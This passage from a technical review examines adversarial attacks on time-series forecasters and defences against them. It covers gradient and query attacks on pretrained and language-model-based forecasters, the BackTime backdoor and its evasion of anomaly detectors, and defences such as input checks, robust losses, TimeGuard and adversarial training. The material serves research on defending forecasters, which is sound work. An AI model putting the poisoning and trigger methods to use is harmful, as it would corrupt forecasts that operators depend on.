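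The targeted attacks support this explanation. When the target was half the clean forecast, PGD moved TimeMoE's forecast 13% further from the target, whereas SimBA moved it 60% closer. SimBA also did better than PGD on the four other scaling, inversion and drift targets.

SimBA may have been allowed larger perturbations than PGD, because its published update rule lacks the projection step that keeps PGD within the budget. But that would have helped SimBA against every model, and PGD did more damage on average to TimesFM, Moirai and UniTS, so gradient masking is the more likely explanation for the TimeMoE result. Running PGD from several starting points, or with a smoothed version of the gating, would test this explanation.

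Using the stronger attack on each dataset changes the ranking. TimeMoE's average RED becomes 0.77 and UniTS's stays at 0.47, so UniTS is the most robust of the four models tested with both attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute its robustness to training on several tasks, but UniTS is the only model in the test trained that way, and it differs from the others in many other ways.

Some of UniTS's results under targeted attack are also hard to explain. When the target changed only the last quarter of the forecast, SimBA left the forecast six times as far from the target as it was before the attack. SimBA keeps a step only if it brings the forecast closer to the target, so the forecast should never end up further away. The attack may have minimised a different error measure from the one reported. Zhang and colleagues conclude that local changes are harder to force than global ones, but these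 scores are weak evidence for that.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test Chronos and TabPFN-TS with PGD because, they say, these models sort values into bins, which makes standard gradient attacks impractical. An attacker can often get around this by ignoring the binning when computing the gradient, so Chronos's low RED under SimBA doesn't show that it would resist a determined white-box attacker.

ZOO was the weakest attack overall, but it was limited to 500 queries. By the published formula, estimating the full gradient for 128 readings requires 256 queries, so ZOO could complete fewer than two full steps of 0.05. Its result is therefore little evidence of how dangerous gradient estimation would be with more queries.

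### Window length, model size and recent readings

Extending the window from 128 to 512 steps improved accuracy on clean data but increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold when the attacker could change half the readings with ε = 0.5. Because this budget is a share of the window, the attacker could change 256 readings in the longer window instead of 64. That alone would quadruple the effect in a linear model whose weights stay the same size. A test with a fixed number of altered readings would show how much of the increase comes from the longer window itself. In tests by Su and colleagues that made one change per reading, longer windows had the opposite effect under attack.

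Larger models tended to be more vulnerable to PGD. The exception was TimesFM, whose 200-million-parameter version was more vulnerable than its 500-million-parameter version. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger version's less accurate forecasts on clean data. If the larger versions of the other models are more accurate on clean data, that could also explain part of the trend. Size had no consistent effect on vulnerability to SimBA.

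Zhang and colleagues used gradients to count how often each time step was among the 25 most sensitive, and found that the latest readings were the most vulnerable. Moirai was also sensitive at certain fixed positions, possibly because it groups readings into blocks. Sensitivity to recent readings helps an attacker on a live system, who may be able to falsify only new readings.

### Random noise

Two papers from 2026 test newer pretrained models with random noise, and each uses the results to promote its own model. The first, *EIDOS* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), compares its model with Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 on GIFT-Eval. It measures error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. The table shows the error at the strongest noise level as a multiple of the error on clean input.

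| Noise | Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 | EIDOS |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 0.8 standard deviations | more than 1.5 | about 1.3 |
| Impulses, intensity 0.2 | more than 2.0 | about 1.7 |

These ratios don't show which model forecasts best under noise, because Chronos-2 was more accurate on clean data. EIDOS had a CRPS of 0.547 on clean data, relative to a simple seasonal forecast, and a 1.31-fold increase brings that to about 0.72. A model with a clean score of 0.48 would reach the same level if its error rose by half.

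Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to their training method. They argue that learning to predict future values, as most pretrained forecasters do, makes a model fit noise. EIDOS also learns to predict an internal summary of the future values, which should keep predictable patterns and discard noise.

The model's input layer may also explain its robustness. It passes every reading through a sine function, whose output stays between −1 and 1, so an extreme reading can't produce an extreme internal value at that point. Zhou and colleagues trained a version with this layer but without the new training method. On clean data, its CRPS was 0.560, compared with 0.547 for the full model. Repeating the comparison with noisy inputs would show whether the layer or the training method provides the robustness.

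*Baguan-TS* (2026) reports a test that adds noise of up to one standard deviation to one dataset from a collection of electricity-price series. TabPFN-TS was the most accurate model on clean data, but its error rose sharply once Gaussian noise reached about a tenth of the series' standard deviation. The error of Baguan-TS, the paper's own model, stayed nearly stable. A single dataset is weak evidence, but TabPFN-TS was also among the more vulnerable models in the attacks of Zhang and colleagues, who had no competing model.

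The same paper tests noise that accumulates from hour to hour as a random walk, and again reports stable results for Baguan-TS. At full strength, the accumulated error typically reaches ten standard deviations after 100 hours. A model that relies on readings with that much error can't forecast the clean future accurately. Baguan-TS may have relied mainly on the other variables it received, or the test may have added the noise to the future values too.

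### Forecasters built on language models

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked three kinds of forecaster using only queries. LLMTime writes the readings as text and prompts a general language model, such as GPT-4, to continue the sequence. Time-LLM converts the series into a form that a language model with fixed weights can process, and was trained on a tenth of each dataset. TimeGPT was trained from scratch on time series, so it isn't a language model in the usual sense, although the paper counts it as one.

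The attack adds a small random signal to the window and checks whether the forecast moves closer to a target of pure noise. It uses the result to estimate a gradient, then changes every reading by 2% of the dataset's mean. In the table, the number before each slash is the change in MSE from Gaussian noise of the same strength, and the number after it is the change from the attack. The table omits the weather data because the errors there are too small after rounding to give useful percentages.

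| Dataset | LLMTime with GPT-4 | Time-LLM | TimeGPT | iTransformer | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 7% / 17% | 15% / 11% | 0% / 2% | 1% / 6% | 1% / 11% |
| ETTh2 | 13% / 30% | −1% / 27% | −1% / 6% | 6% / 5% | 0% / 2% |
| Istanbul traffic | 10% / 76% | 13% / 17% | −2% / 1% | 2% / 1% | 1% / 5% |
| Exchange rates | 15% / 70% | 5% / 38% | 29% / 126% | 29% / 44% | 16% / 11% |

Liu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are less robust than iTransformer and TimesNet, which were trained on each dataset. The results for LLMTime with GPT-4 support this on all four datasets, but those for TimeGPT are mixed. The attack barely affected TimeGPT on ETTh1 and the traffic data but more than doubled its error on exchange rates. Exchange rates usually change little from day to day, so a 2% perturbation is large for them. Even random noise raised iTransformer's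 error on them by 29%.

The attack is probably far from the strongest possible. Its published formula divides a single number, the change in the loss, by the random signal at each step. The estimated gradient therefore has either the same sign as the random signal at every step or the opposite sign at every step, and the queries only determine which. In a linear forecaster with 96 weights of equal size, such a pattern typically moves the forecast only a tenth as far as the worst change does. Small effects in the table therefore don't show that a model is safe.

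The results have no error bars, and random noise did more damage than the attack in four of the 20 comparisons. The language models in the LLMTime tests (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa 2 and Mistral) are several generations old, so the results may not hold for current models.

### Why pretrained models might be fragile

Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretrained models rely on strong assumptions about typical series, such as regular cycles and smoothness, and can't recover when a fault breaks these patterns. But a model with such assumptions should resist a false jump, and these models seem to continue it instead.

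It is more likely that pretrained models rely too heavily on the input window. A forecaster trained on one city's load can learn its usual range, but a zero-shot model has to infer the range from the window, so it may treat a false level as normal for an unfamiliar series. Chronos-2 and all six models in the attack study also rescale each window in some form, which removes further information about the normal level. This could explain large errors under lasting faults, but not TimesFM's extreme result under PGD, since Moirai, UniTS and TimeMoE use the same kind of rescaling and had much lower scores.

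None of these studies runs the same attacks on a pretrained model and on the same network trained only on the target series. That comparison would separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture. The studies also don't run gradient attacks on Chronos-2 or Moirai 2, or test whether perturbations computed on a public model still work after an operator has trained it further on private data. If those perturbations still work, keeping the adapted model secret would offer little protection.

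### Protecting a model that the operator can't retrain

Customers who use TimeGPT through its interface can't change its parameters. Training large pretrained forecasters on attacked inputs can also be costly, as Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Detect, Repair and Audit*. They therefore check the input before acting on the forecast, as do Ma and colleagues.

Ma and colleagues detect attacks by using these models' ability to accept windows of different lengths. Their method splits the window in two, for example into odd and even readings, makes a forecast from each half and measures the correlation between the two forecasts. The forecasts should agree for a clean input, while an attack designed for the full window may affect the halves differently. The operator uses clean data to set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of normal inputs trigger it, and can pick the readings at random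 to make the check harder to predict.

Shi and colleagues combine six detectors that examine different features of the input and the forecast. When the detectors reject an input, the system smooths it, using a similar clean period from the same customer as a guide. The test attacks came from the query method of Liu, Jiang and colleagues and from a generator of artificial anomalies. The best version had an F1 score above 0.91 for every combination of dataset and attack, and the smoothing reduced the squared difference between the attacked and clean inputs by up to 83%.

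The success of Ma and colleagues' check against the query method may not carry over to smoother attacks, because the query method's random signs add jagged noise that differs between neighbouring readings. The scaling attack of Anand and Pappas multiplies every reading by the same factor. Forecasts from the odd and even readings would then rise by about the same proportion, which would not affect their correlation, so the check would probably miss the attack.

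## How can a forecaster learn from contaminated training data?

When false readings get into the training data by accident, an operator can limit the harm by changing the training loss, cleaning the data or leaving out the worst windows. These methods offer little protection against a pattern that an attacker has planted, because the model can learn it as easily as a real one.

### How much one outlier counts

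If a model has ten training residuals, nine of size 1 and one of size 10, the outlier accounts for 100 of the 109 units of squared loss but only 10 of the 19 units of absolute loss.

Training follows the gradient of the loss, so the choice of loss affects how strongly an outlier influences the forecaster. Under squared loss, each residual pulls on the forecast in proportion to its size. If one of ten residuals is an outlier larger than the other nine combined, it pulls harder than all of them together. Under absolute loss, every residual pulls equally hard, so the same outlier supplies only a tenth of the total pull.

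The Huber loss combines the two. For a residual r and a threshold k, it is

r²/2 if |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − k²/2 otherwise

The pull grows with the residual up to k and then stays constant. With k = 2, the outlier pulls twice as hard as each ordinary residual. Adaptive robust losses add a shape parameter that training adjusts along with the model's weights. One end of the parameter's range gives squared loss. Values further along give losses such as log(1 + r²/2), whose pull fades for large residuals. It is 0.67 at a residual of 1 and 0.20 at 10.

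These losses have a drawback when the data are clean. If the errors are normally distributed, estimating a typical value with absolute loss takes about 57% more data than with squared loss for the same precision. Huber loss with a threshold of 1.345 standard deviations takes about 5% more. An adaptive loss can return to nearly the squared shape, but training has to estimate that shape from the same data. If the shape gives less weight to large residuals, real extremes also have less influence on the forecaster.

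Absolute loss also trains a forecaster to predict the median rather than the mean. If a pump draws 10 kW in 40% of hours, at unpredictable times, and nothing otherwise, the best forecast is 4 kW under squared loss and 0 under absolute loss. A utility that added up thousands of such zero forecasts would buy far too little power.

On some real data, training with absolute loss instead of squared loss doesn't reduce accuracy, even when no anomalies have been added. In *RobustTSF*, Cheng, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained an LSTM on hourly electricity and traffic data without added anomalies. Absolute loss gave a slightly lower test MSE than squared loss on both datasets (0.070 against 0.071 for electricity, and 0.105 against 0.112 for traffic). The researchers suspect that the original records already contain some false readings.

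### Cleaning the record first

The older statistical approach removes outliers before the final fit. Cheng and colleagues describe the classic version for neural networks, which Connor and others published in 1994. It trains a forecaster on the contaminated series and compares its predictions with the readings. Where the two differ by more than a threshold, it replaces the reading with the prediction, then trains a new forecaster on the repaired series. The result depends heavily on the threshold, and the model used to detect outliers has itself been trained on them. Impulse indicator saturation instead gives each time step its own correction term in a regression and keeps only the statistically significant terms. Petropoulos and colleagues list software for this method.

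Other methods clean each reading as it arrives. Simple exponential smoothing forecasts with a running level, which moves a fixed share of the way towards each new reading. Gelper, Fried and Croux (2010), in *Robust forecasting with exponential and Holt–Winters smoothing*, apply the usual update to a cleaned reading. *Robust Factorization of Real-world Tensor Streams with Patterns, Missing Values, and Outliers* (2021) gives their rule as

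cleaned reading = forecast + σ · ψ((reading − forecast) / σ)

where σ is a running estimate of the typical forecast error and ψ cuts off any value beyond ±k. The update of σ also limits the effect of large errors, since an outlier that inflated σ would make the next one look normal.

For example, suppose the level is 100, σ = 2, k = 2 and the share is 0.3. A false reading of 150 raises the ordinary level to 115. The robust method treats the reading as 104 and raises the level to only 101.2. But if demand has really jumped to 150, the robust forecast lags far behind at first. In simulations, Gelper and colleagues found that the robust method forecast well both with and without outliers.

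Later methods detect outliers and fit the smoothing model in a single optimisation. Abrami, Aravkin and Kim (2017), in *Time Series Using Exponential Smoothing Cells*, pose this as a convex problem, which rules out poor local solutions. *Solving Convex Quadratic Optimization with Indicators Over Structured Graphs* (2026) uses yes-or-no variables to mark outliers. It is motivated by a trade-off in ordinary smoothing, where giving each new observation little weight dampens outliers but makes the forecast lag.

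### False targets and false inputs

*RobustTSF* avoids repairing the data. Cheng and colleagues assume that each reading is false with probability η, independently of the others, and define three types of anomaly:

- A constant anomaly adds a fixed offset to the true value.
- A missing anomaly replaces the true value with a fixed number, such as zero.
- A Gaussian anomaly adds a random error from a normal distribution with a large variance.

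They analyse false targets and false inputs separately. A loss is robust, in their sense, if minimising it on windows with clean inputs and some false targets gives the same model as minimising it on clean data. Their theorem for constant and missing anomalies needs two conditions. Fewer than half the targets may be false, and for each window the loss against the true target plus the loss against the false one must equal a number C that doesn't depend on the forecast. The expected loss on contaminated data is then

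(1 − η) · loss + η · (C − loss) = (1 − 2η) · loss + ηC

where "loss" is the loss against the true target. Since 1 − 2η is positive, the same model minimises both sides.

Absolute loss meets the second condition only while the forecast lies between the true and the false value. If these values are 10 and 15, the losses against them add up to 5 for a forecast of 11 (1 + 4) or 12 (2 + 3), but to 7 for a forecast of 9 (1 + 6). Real future values scatter around even the best forecast, so the forecast often lies outside that range.

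The guarantee is therefore weaker in practice than it appears from the theorem. Suppose the true values scatter normally around the best forecast with a standard deviation of 1, and 30% of the targets are 5 too high. Squared loss shifts the forecast by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and absolute loss still shifts it by about 0.57. Doubling the offset to 10 doubles the shift under squared loss but hardly changes it under absolute loss.

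For Gaussian anomalies, Cheng and colleagues prove that both losses still have their minimum at the true value, because the errors are symmetric around it. This holds on average over unlimited data, so a small training set can give a poor model.

An experiment in which only the targets were false is consistent with this analysis. With 20% missing anomalies in the traffic data, the test MAE rose from 0.194 to 0.210 under absolute loss and from 0.196 to 0.302 under squared loss.

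False inputs do a different kind of damage by weakening the relationship that the model learns. Suppose the next value always equals the last reading, so the correct weight is 1. If the readings have a variance of 1 and a fifth of them contain an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, the errors have an average variance of 0.8. Squared loss then gives a weight of 1/(1 + 0.8), or 0.56, however much data there is, so the model will later respond too weakly to correct readings. Absolute loss can't fully prevent this, because the gradient for a weight includes the input reading as a factor, so a large enough input error can still dominate.

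Cheng and colleagues found in experiments, but did not prove, that input anomalies far from the target hardly matter, which they call sample robustness. On the electricity data, the clean MAE was 0.182. With 20% missing anomalies, it was 0.182 when the anomalies were at the start of the window, 0.183 when they were in the middle and 0.223 when they were at the end. On exchange rates, the same anomalies raised the MAE from 0.047 to 0.050 at the start or in the middle, but to 0.214 at the end.

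### How RobustTSF selects its training windows

This finding makes it practical to discard windows. With 16 readings in a window and 10% of readings false, only 19% of windows have no false inputs at all, so keeping only clean windows would waste most of the data. Checking just the end of each window loses far less. The algorithm has four steps:

1. It fits a smooth trend s to the whole series z by minimising Σ|zₜ − sₜ| + λ · Σ|sₜ₋₁ − 2sₜ + sₜ₊₁|, with λ = 0.3. The first sum keeps the trend close to the readings, and the second penalises bends.
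2. It cuts the series and the trend into matching windows.
3. It gives each window an anomaly score, a weighted sum of the distances between readings and trend. The weights are larger near the target. In the main experiments, only the end of the window counts.
4. It trains the forecaster with absolute loss on windows that score below 0.3, measured in standard deviations of the series.

The selection ignores the targets, so false ones remain, and the absolute loss has to limit their effect. A sharp real peak can also stand far from the trend, in which case the model would see few examples of what follows such peaks.

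Cheng and colleagues tested the method with a small LSTM that predicted one hour ahead from 16 readings. The constant offset was half a standard deviation, and missing readings became zero, the mean of the standardised data. The table gives the MAE on clean test data when 30% of the training readings were false.

| Training method | Electricity, none added | Electricity, constant | Electricity, missing | Electricity, Gaussian | Traffic, missing |
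|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.187 | 0.239 | 0.305 | 0.227 | 0.446 |
| Absolute loss | 0.182 | 0.206 | 0.225 | 0.210 | 0.295 |
| Detect, replace, retrain | 0.184 | 0.214 | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.280 |
| Replace during training | 0.183 | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.209 | 0.233 |
| Keep low-loss windows | 0.180 | 0.209 | 0.214 | 0.204 | 0.325 |
| RobustTSF | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.243 |

RobustTSF has the lowest error except on traffic data with missing readings, where replacing values during training does better. These figures come from the epoch with the lowest error on a clean test set, and an operator would not have such a set. But the errors after the last epoch lead to the same conclusion. On the electricity data, they were 0.177 to 0.204 for RobustTSF and 0.219 to 0.245 for absolute loss alone.

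Selecting windows accounts for most of the gain with constant and Gaussian anomalies. Selection with squared loss gave errors on the electricity data of 0.193 for constant anomalies and 0.181 for Gaussian ones, close to the full method's. The error was 0.249 with missing anomalies, so the absolute loss matters more in that case. The method also helped larger networks. It reduced FEDformer's MAE from 0.271 to 0.195 on the electricity data with 30% missing anomalies.

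Long runs of false readings are harder to handle. Cheng and colleagues tested runs in which each false reading had a 90% chance of being followed by a similar one. RobustTSF's MAE was 0.198, barely below the 0.200 achieved by replacing values during training. If the fitted trend tracks a long run of false readings, they look normal, so the filter could miss a frozen or drifting sensor.

Careful training also does little to protect a forecaster from false readings at prediction time. RobustTSF's MAE was 0.302 when 5% of the test readings were missing, even though it replaced suspicious final readings with the trend. Its MAE was lower, at 0.194, when 30% of the training readings were missing but the test set was clean.

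### A loss that discourages fitting the noise

Small random errors in every target cause another problem, because a flexible network can memorise them. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *RI-Loss*, calculate how much noise a linear fit absorbs. With 100 noisy values and ten free parameters, it is a tenth of the noise variance. Their alternative to squared error is

MSE + λ · exp(−τ · HSIC(residuals, noise))

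The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how strongly two sequences depend on each other and is zero when they are independent. The added term is small when the residuals depend strongly on the noise, which should mean that the forecast excludes the noise.

Wang, Shang and colleagues ran a noise test, without any training, on 1,000 points of a sine wave with Gaussian noise. As a stand-in for a forecast, they took the clean sine wave and added noise to a growing share of its points. The loss was lowest when that share was about 50% with τ = 50, and about 60% with τ = 100. They interpret this minimum as the best balance between fitting the signal and rejecting noise.

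The result is less favourable than it sounds. The paper describes the MSE as falling while the share rises, which is possible only if the added noise is the same noise as in the observations. The MSE alone would then be lowest for a forecast that copied all the noise. The new loss avoids that extreme, but it is still lower for a forecast that copies half the noise than for the clean sine wave.

The test also relies on knowing the actual noise. On real data, the method has to use a randomly generated series instead, and the test doesn't show why an unrelated series should help. However, Wang, Shang and colleagues report better forecasts with five models on eight standard benchmarks.

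### Patterns planted by an attacker

In a backdoor attack, an attacker alters the training data so that a short pattern in the input, the trigger, later makes the model produce a forecast of the attacker's choice. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The attacker must be able to change both the training data and the live input.

In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced backdoor attacks on forecasters of several series. The method inserts a four-step trigger into some of the series, followed by a seven-step target pattern. It favours moments that a clean model forecasts poorly, where they found the attack works best. A separate network shapes each trigger to fit the preceding readings, within a size limit.

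The forecasters predicted 12 steps from the previous 12, and the attack used 3% of time steps and 30% of the series. The 3% figure may understate the change. If the attack alters 11 separate readings for each selected step, it could overwrite up to a third of each affected series.

On PEMS03, a Californian traffic dataset, the forecasts of three backdoored models after a trigger had an average MAE of 17.5 against the attacker's pattern. Their MAE against the truth on clean inputs was 18.2, so they followed the attacker's pattern about as closely as they normally followed real traffic. Models trained on clean data had an MAE of 17.3 against the truth, so ordinary accuracy tests would hardly reveal the backdoor. Elaborate triggers aren't always necessary, since random triggers gave FEDformer an MAE of 15.7 against the attacker's pattern, compared with 14.1 for BackTime.

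Lin and colleagues also used two anomaly detectors to look for the altered segments. The detectors' area under the ROC curve (AUC) was between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. In 2025, *BadTime* extended backdoor attacks from 12-step forecasts to 720-step ones.

Robust losses are poorly suited to defending against backdoor attacks. They reduce the influence of targets that the model predicts poorly, but a trigger makes its target pattern easy to predict. Once the model has learned the connection, the poisoned examples have small, normal-looking residuals.

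### Why defences built for classifiers fail

*TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted thirteen backdoor defences from classification and tested them on forecasters. It measured the error on clean inputs and the distance between the triggered forecast and the attacker's target, which a defence should increase. A combined rating runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning roughly no improvement.

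Most of the defences failed. Some judge each window as a whole or try to reconstruct a trigger across all the channels, so when an attacker alters only 30% of the channels, the clean ones hide the signal. The window filters scored at most 0.54 on PEMS03.

Other defences look for examples with unusual training losses, because classifiers often learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. In forecasting, the losses of poisoned and clean windows become nearly equal within a few epochs. Overlapping windows make the two even harder to tell apart, because many contain only part of a trigger. The two defences of this kind had an average rating of 0.497.

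Further training on verified clean data helped somewhat, as did PDB, which plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's. PDB was the best of the thirteen, but all these methods need data that the operator knows to be clean. The three defences that check inputs at prediction time barely beat guessing, with an average AUC of 0.55 for the best of them, and they made forecasting 4 to 100 times slower.

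### Training by channel

*TimeGuard* checks each channel of each window separately. If an attacker has altered 30 of a window's 100 channels, training can still use the other 70. The model receives the whole window as input, but its loss includes only the channels that the method currently classifies as reliable.

The initial selection applies two tests. In the first, a separate network learns to reconstruct the past from the future, and the method keeps the 20% of windows with the lowest reconstruction error. A backdoor links the trigger to what follows and needn't work in reverse, so poisoned windows should have high error. The second test measures how closely each window resembles its nearest neighbours around the boundary between input and target. Poisoned windows tend to resemble one another, so the method keeps the 20% that least resemble their neighbours. Only windows that pass both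 tests enter the trusted pool.

After ten epochs on this pool, the method gradually expands it to half the data. At each update it admits the windows with the lowest loss from among the most distinctive ones, because selecting by loss alone would readmit the poisoned windows. The table shows the results under BackTime, averaged over three models. The first number is the MAE on clean inputs, and the second is the distance from the attacker's target.

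| Dataset | No defence | PDB | TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.6 / 14.2 | 19.0 / 22.4 | 18.0 / 39.3 |
| Weather | 10.8 / 15.9 | 11.7 / 56.4 | 10.7 / 66.5 |
| ETTm1 | 1.11 / 0.81 | 1.27 / 1.42 | 1.27 / 1.44 |

TimeGuard clearly beats PDB on PEMS03 without needing verified data. On ETTm1 the two are almost equal. TimeGuard's clean error on ETTm1 is 14% above the undefended model's, so the abstract's claim that clean performance stays within 5% doesn't hold there.

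A forecast far from the attacker's target can also be wrong. Under an attack with random triggers on PEMS03, TimeGuard's forecasts were 104.7 from the target. In tests by Lin and colleagues on the same dataset, forecasts from clean models with clean inputs were only 35.6 from the target. The models differed, but the gap suggests that the trigger still badly distorts the forecast, though not in the way the attacker wanted.

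Judging channels separately is essential to the method. Without it, the distance under BackTime on PEMS03 fell from 39.3 to 14.9, close to the value with no defence. Removing both initial tests reduced the distance only to 38.6, although Nguyen and colleagues also call these tests critical. Replacing the later selection with one based on loss alone reduced it to 22.9.

The TimeGuard paper also tests an adaptive attack that makes the planted patterns consistent in reverse and less alike. The attack reduced TimeGuard's distance from 39.3 to 30.6, still twice the 15.3 of an undefended model under the same attack. Making the patterns less alike also weakened the attack slightly, which fits the paper's theoretical argument that a backdoor works best when its examples are similar. Training took 1.58 times as long with the defence, but forecasting took no longer.

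## Does training on attacked inputs protect a forecaster?

Adversarial training can protect a forecaster well against the kind of attack used in training, but it often makes clean forecasts less accurate, and the protection doesn't always extend to other attacks. The method trains the model on inputs altered to increase its error. Most of the evidence comes from 2022–2024 studies of small recurrent and convolutional networks, so the error figures below are for older models.

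### One training step

Madry and others formulated adversarial training for image classifiers in 2017 as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average, over all training pairs (x, y), of max loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all δ in S

Here θ is the model's parameters, and S is again the set of allowed changes. The maximum is the attack and the minimum is ordinary training, so each training step has two parts. First, PGD or another attack uses the current parameters to compute a harmful change to each window. Then the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered windows, with the true future values as targets. The next step computes new changes, because the old ones may no longer be the worst for the new parameters.

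The earlier forecaster with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8 forecasts 2.5 from the window (4, 1, 1), and the true value is 2.4. An attack that can change each reading by up to 0.1 changes the window to (4.1, 0.9, 1.1) and raises the forecast to 2.66. Under absolute loss, the gradient for each weight is the reading it multiplies, because the forecast is too high. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on the attacked window changes the weights to 0.459, −0.309 and 0.789. A step on the clean window would have given 0.46, −0.31 and 0.79, so training on the attacked window leaves every weight 0.001 closer to zero.

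### The hidden penalty

This extra shrinkage is the whole effect of adversarial training on a linear forecaster with absolute loss. Let r = y − w·x be the error on the clean window. As in the earlier examples, changes of up to ε per reading can move the forecast by up to ε‖w‖₁ in either direction, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. The worst error is therefore

max |r − w·δ| = |r| + ε‖w‖₁

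The second term is the same for every window, so the average loss over the training set is the clean MAE plus ε‖w‖₁. Training on attacked inputs is therefore identical to training on clean inputs with an ℓ1 penalty weighted by the attack budget ε.

The penalty protects the forecaster because the ℓ1 norm determines how far such an attack can move the forecast. It reduces accuracy on clean inputs because the weights that minimise the penalised loss usually don't minimise the clean error. Suppose giving an older reading a weight of 0.3 lowers the clean MAE by 0.02. With a limit of 0.1, this weight adds 0.03 to the penalty, so the penalised loss is lower without it. With a limit of 0.05, it adds only 0.015 and is worth keeping.

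A large enough budget makes the forecaster useless. Each unit of weight can lower the MAE by at most the readings' mean absolute deviation, which is about 0.8 standard deviations for normally distributed data. If ε is larger than that, every weight raises the penalty by more than it can lower the MAE, so the best linear forecaster is a constant. A small budget may improve accuracy on new data, because the penalty shrinks the weights, which is a standard remedy for overfitting.

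Training a forecaster to resist small changes to every input can also increase the harm from a single large change. At a limit of 0.1, the penalty is 0.48 for the forecaster with 96 weights of size 0.05 and 0.10 for the one that repeats the last value. Adversarial training therefore favours repeating the last value unless its clean MAE is more than 0.38 higher. However, a single spike at the worst place moves the forecast that repeats the last value twenty times as far as it moves the other.

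In a neural network, the derivatives of the forecast with respect to the inputs play the role of a linear model's weights, so adversarial training roughly penalises their ℓ1 norm. Adversarial training works only if the attack finds input changes that raise the error almost as much as possible. If the training attack is weak, the network can learn to resist that attack while remaining vulnerable to others, a problem called gradient masking. A fair test therefore recomputes the attack on the retrained model, includes attacks not used in training, and reports the error on clean inputs.

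### Wind power

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) compared two models that forecast wind power over eight hours. A convolutional network predicted Germany's total wind power output from five maps of forecast wind speed for every hour, each with 8,500 grid points. An LSTM predicted the output of individual wind farms from their last 12 hours of output and a wind speed forecast for the site.

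The attacker could change each wind speed by up to 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 metres per second. Based on the power curve of a common turbine, a change of this size should never alter the output by more than 10% of capacity. The researchers attacked every training window with 100 steps of PGD and trained only on the attacked versions. The table gives the RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity. The noise column shows the worst of 100 random changes of the same maximum size.

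| Forecaster and training | Clean | Noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| Germany, adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |
| Single farms, ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| Single farms, adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |

Training the German wind-power forecaster on attacked inputs removed most of the damage from attacks but raised its error on unattacked inputs by 19%. Without this training, PGD attacks shifted the forecast by at least 41% of capacity, over four times what the change in wind could physically cause. Most of the sensitivity that the training removed was therefore spurious.

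Training lowered the LSTM's error under attack by only 0.31 points and raised its clean error by 0.34, so it would reduce average error only if attacks were present more than about half the time. For the German network, that threshold is below 3%. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference in vulnerability. This is consistent with the linear case, in which the advantage of an attack over noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

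They also tested attacks with goals not used in the training attack, under the same limit on the changes. Some aimed to pull the forecast towards a chosen curve, and others to push it into a chosen range. They scored robustness from 0 to 1, combining the loss of accuracy with the attacker's progress towards the goal. For the German network, adversarial training raised the score from at most 0.01 to 0.69–0.79 for the curves, and from at most 0.10 to 0.46–0.67 for the ranges.

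These tests also suggest that the 7.77% in the table is too low. The accuracy part of the score is e^(1 − R), where R is the attacked RMSE divided by the clean RMSE. For the retrained German network, it was 0.82 (R of about 1.2) under unconstrained PGD, which was meant to cause the largest possible error, but 0.61 (R of about 1.5) under the attack that pushed the forecast above 75% of capacity. An attack with an extra constraint can't do more harm than the true worst case, so unconstrained PGD had missed input changes that do much more harm.

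One possible reason is that PGD always started from the clean window, so it tended to push the forecast further in the direction of its existing error, even where pushing it the other way would have done more harm. Heinrich and colleagues left out random starts because these had made no significant difference in preliminary tests. Running PGD from several starts on the retrained network would show how much of its apparent robustness is real.

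### Reused attacks and a misleading percentage

Some studies test the retrained model on attacks computed for the original model, which can greatly exaggerate the protection. Suppose retraining changes the weights from 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The old attack, which moved the forecast by 0.16, now moves it by 0.04, an apparent reduction of 75%. An attack computed for the new weights moves it by 0.10, so the real reduction is 38%.

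In *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, Galib and Bashyal (2023) retrained seven networks on a mixture of clean and attacked data, then measured their error on test data perturbed before the retraining. FGSM had raised the GRU's RMSE on hourly power consumption from 0.02 to 0.28, and retraining lowered it to 0.06. The gains were smaller on hurricane wind speeds, and the LSTM's RMSE on data perturbed by PGD rose from 0.28 to 0.30 after retraining. The paper doesn't report error on clean data after retraining, so it doesn't show whether the defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack. Because the test data were perturbed before retraining, the results also don't show how well the defence would work against a new attack.

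Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) do report errors on clean inputs in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*. One LSTM predicted a household's daily power use, and another predicted how many days a hard disk had left before failure. The attacks changed each input by 5% to 25% of its range for the household and by about 1% to 4% for the disks. The researchers added attacked copies to the training data and tested each model on the same type of attack. The table shows the RMSE for BIM, the stronger attack. The errors under attack before this training are averages over five limits on the size of the change.

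| Data | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household power | 0.076 | 0.080 | 0.291 | 0.095 |
| Hard disks | 0.072 | 0.013 | 0.249 | 0.013 |

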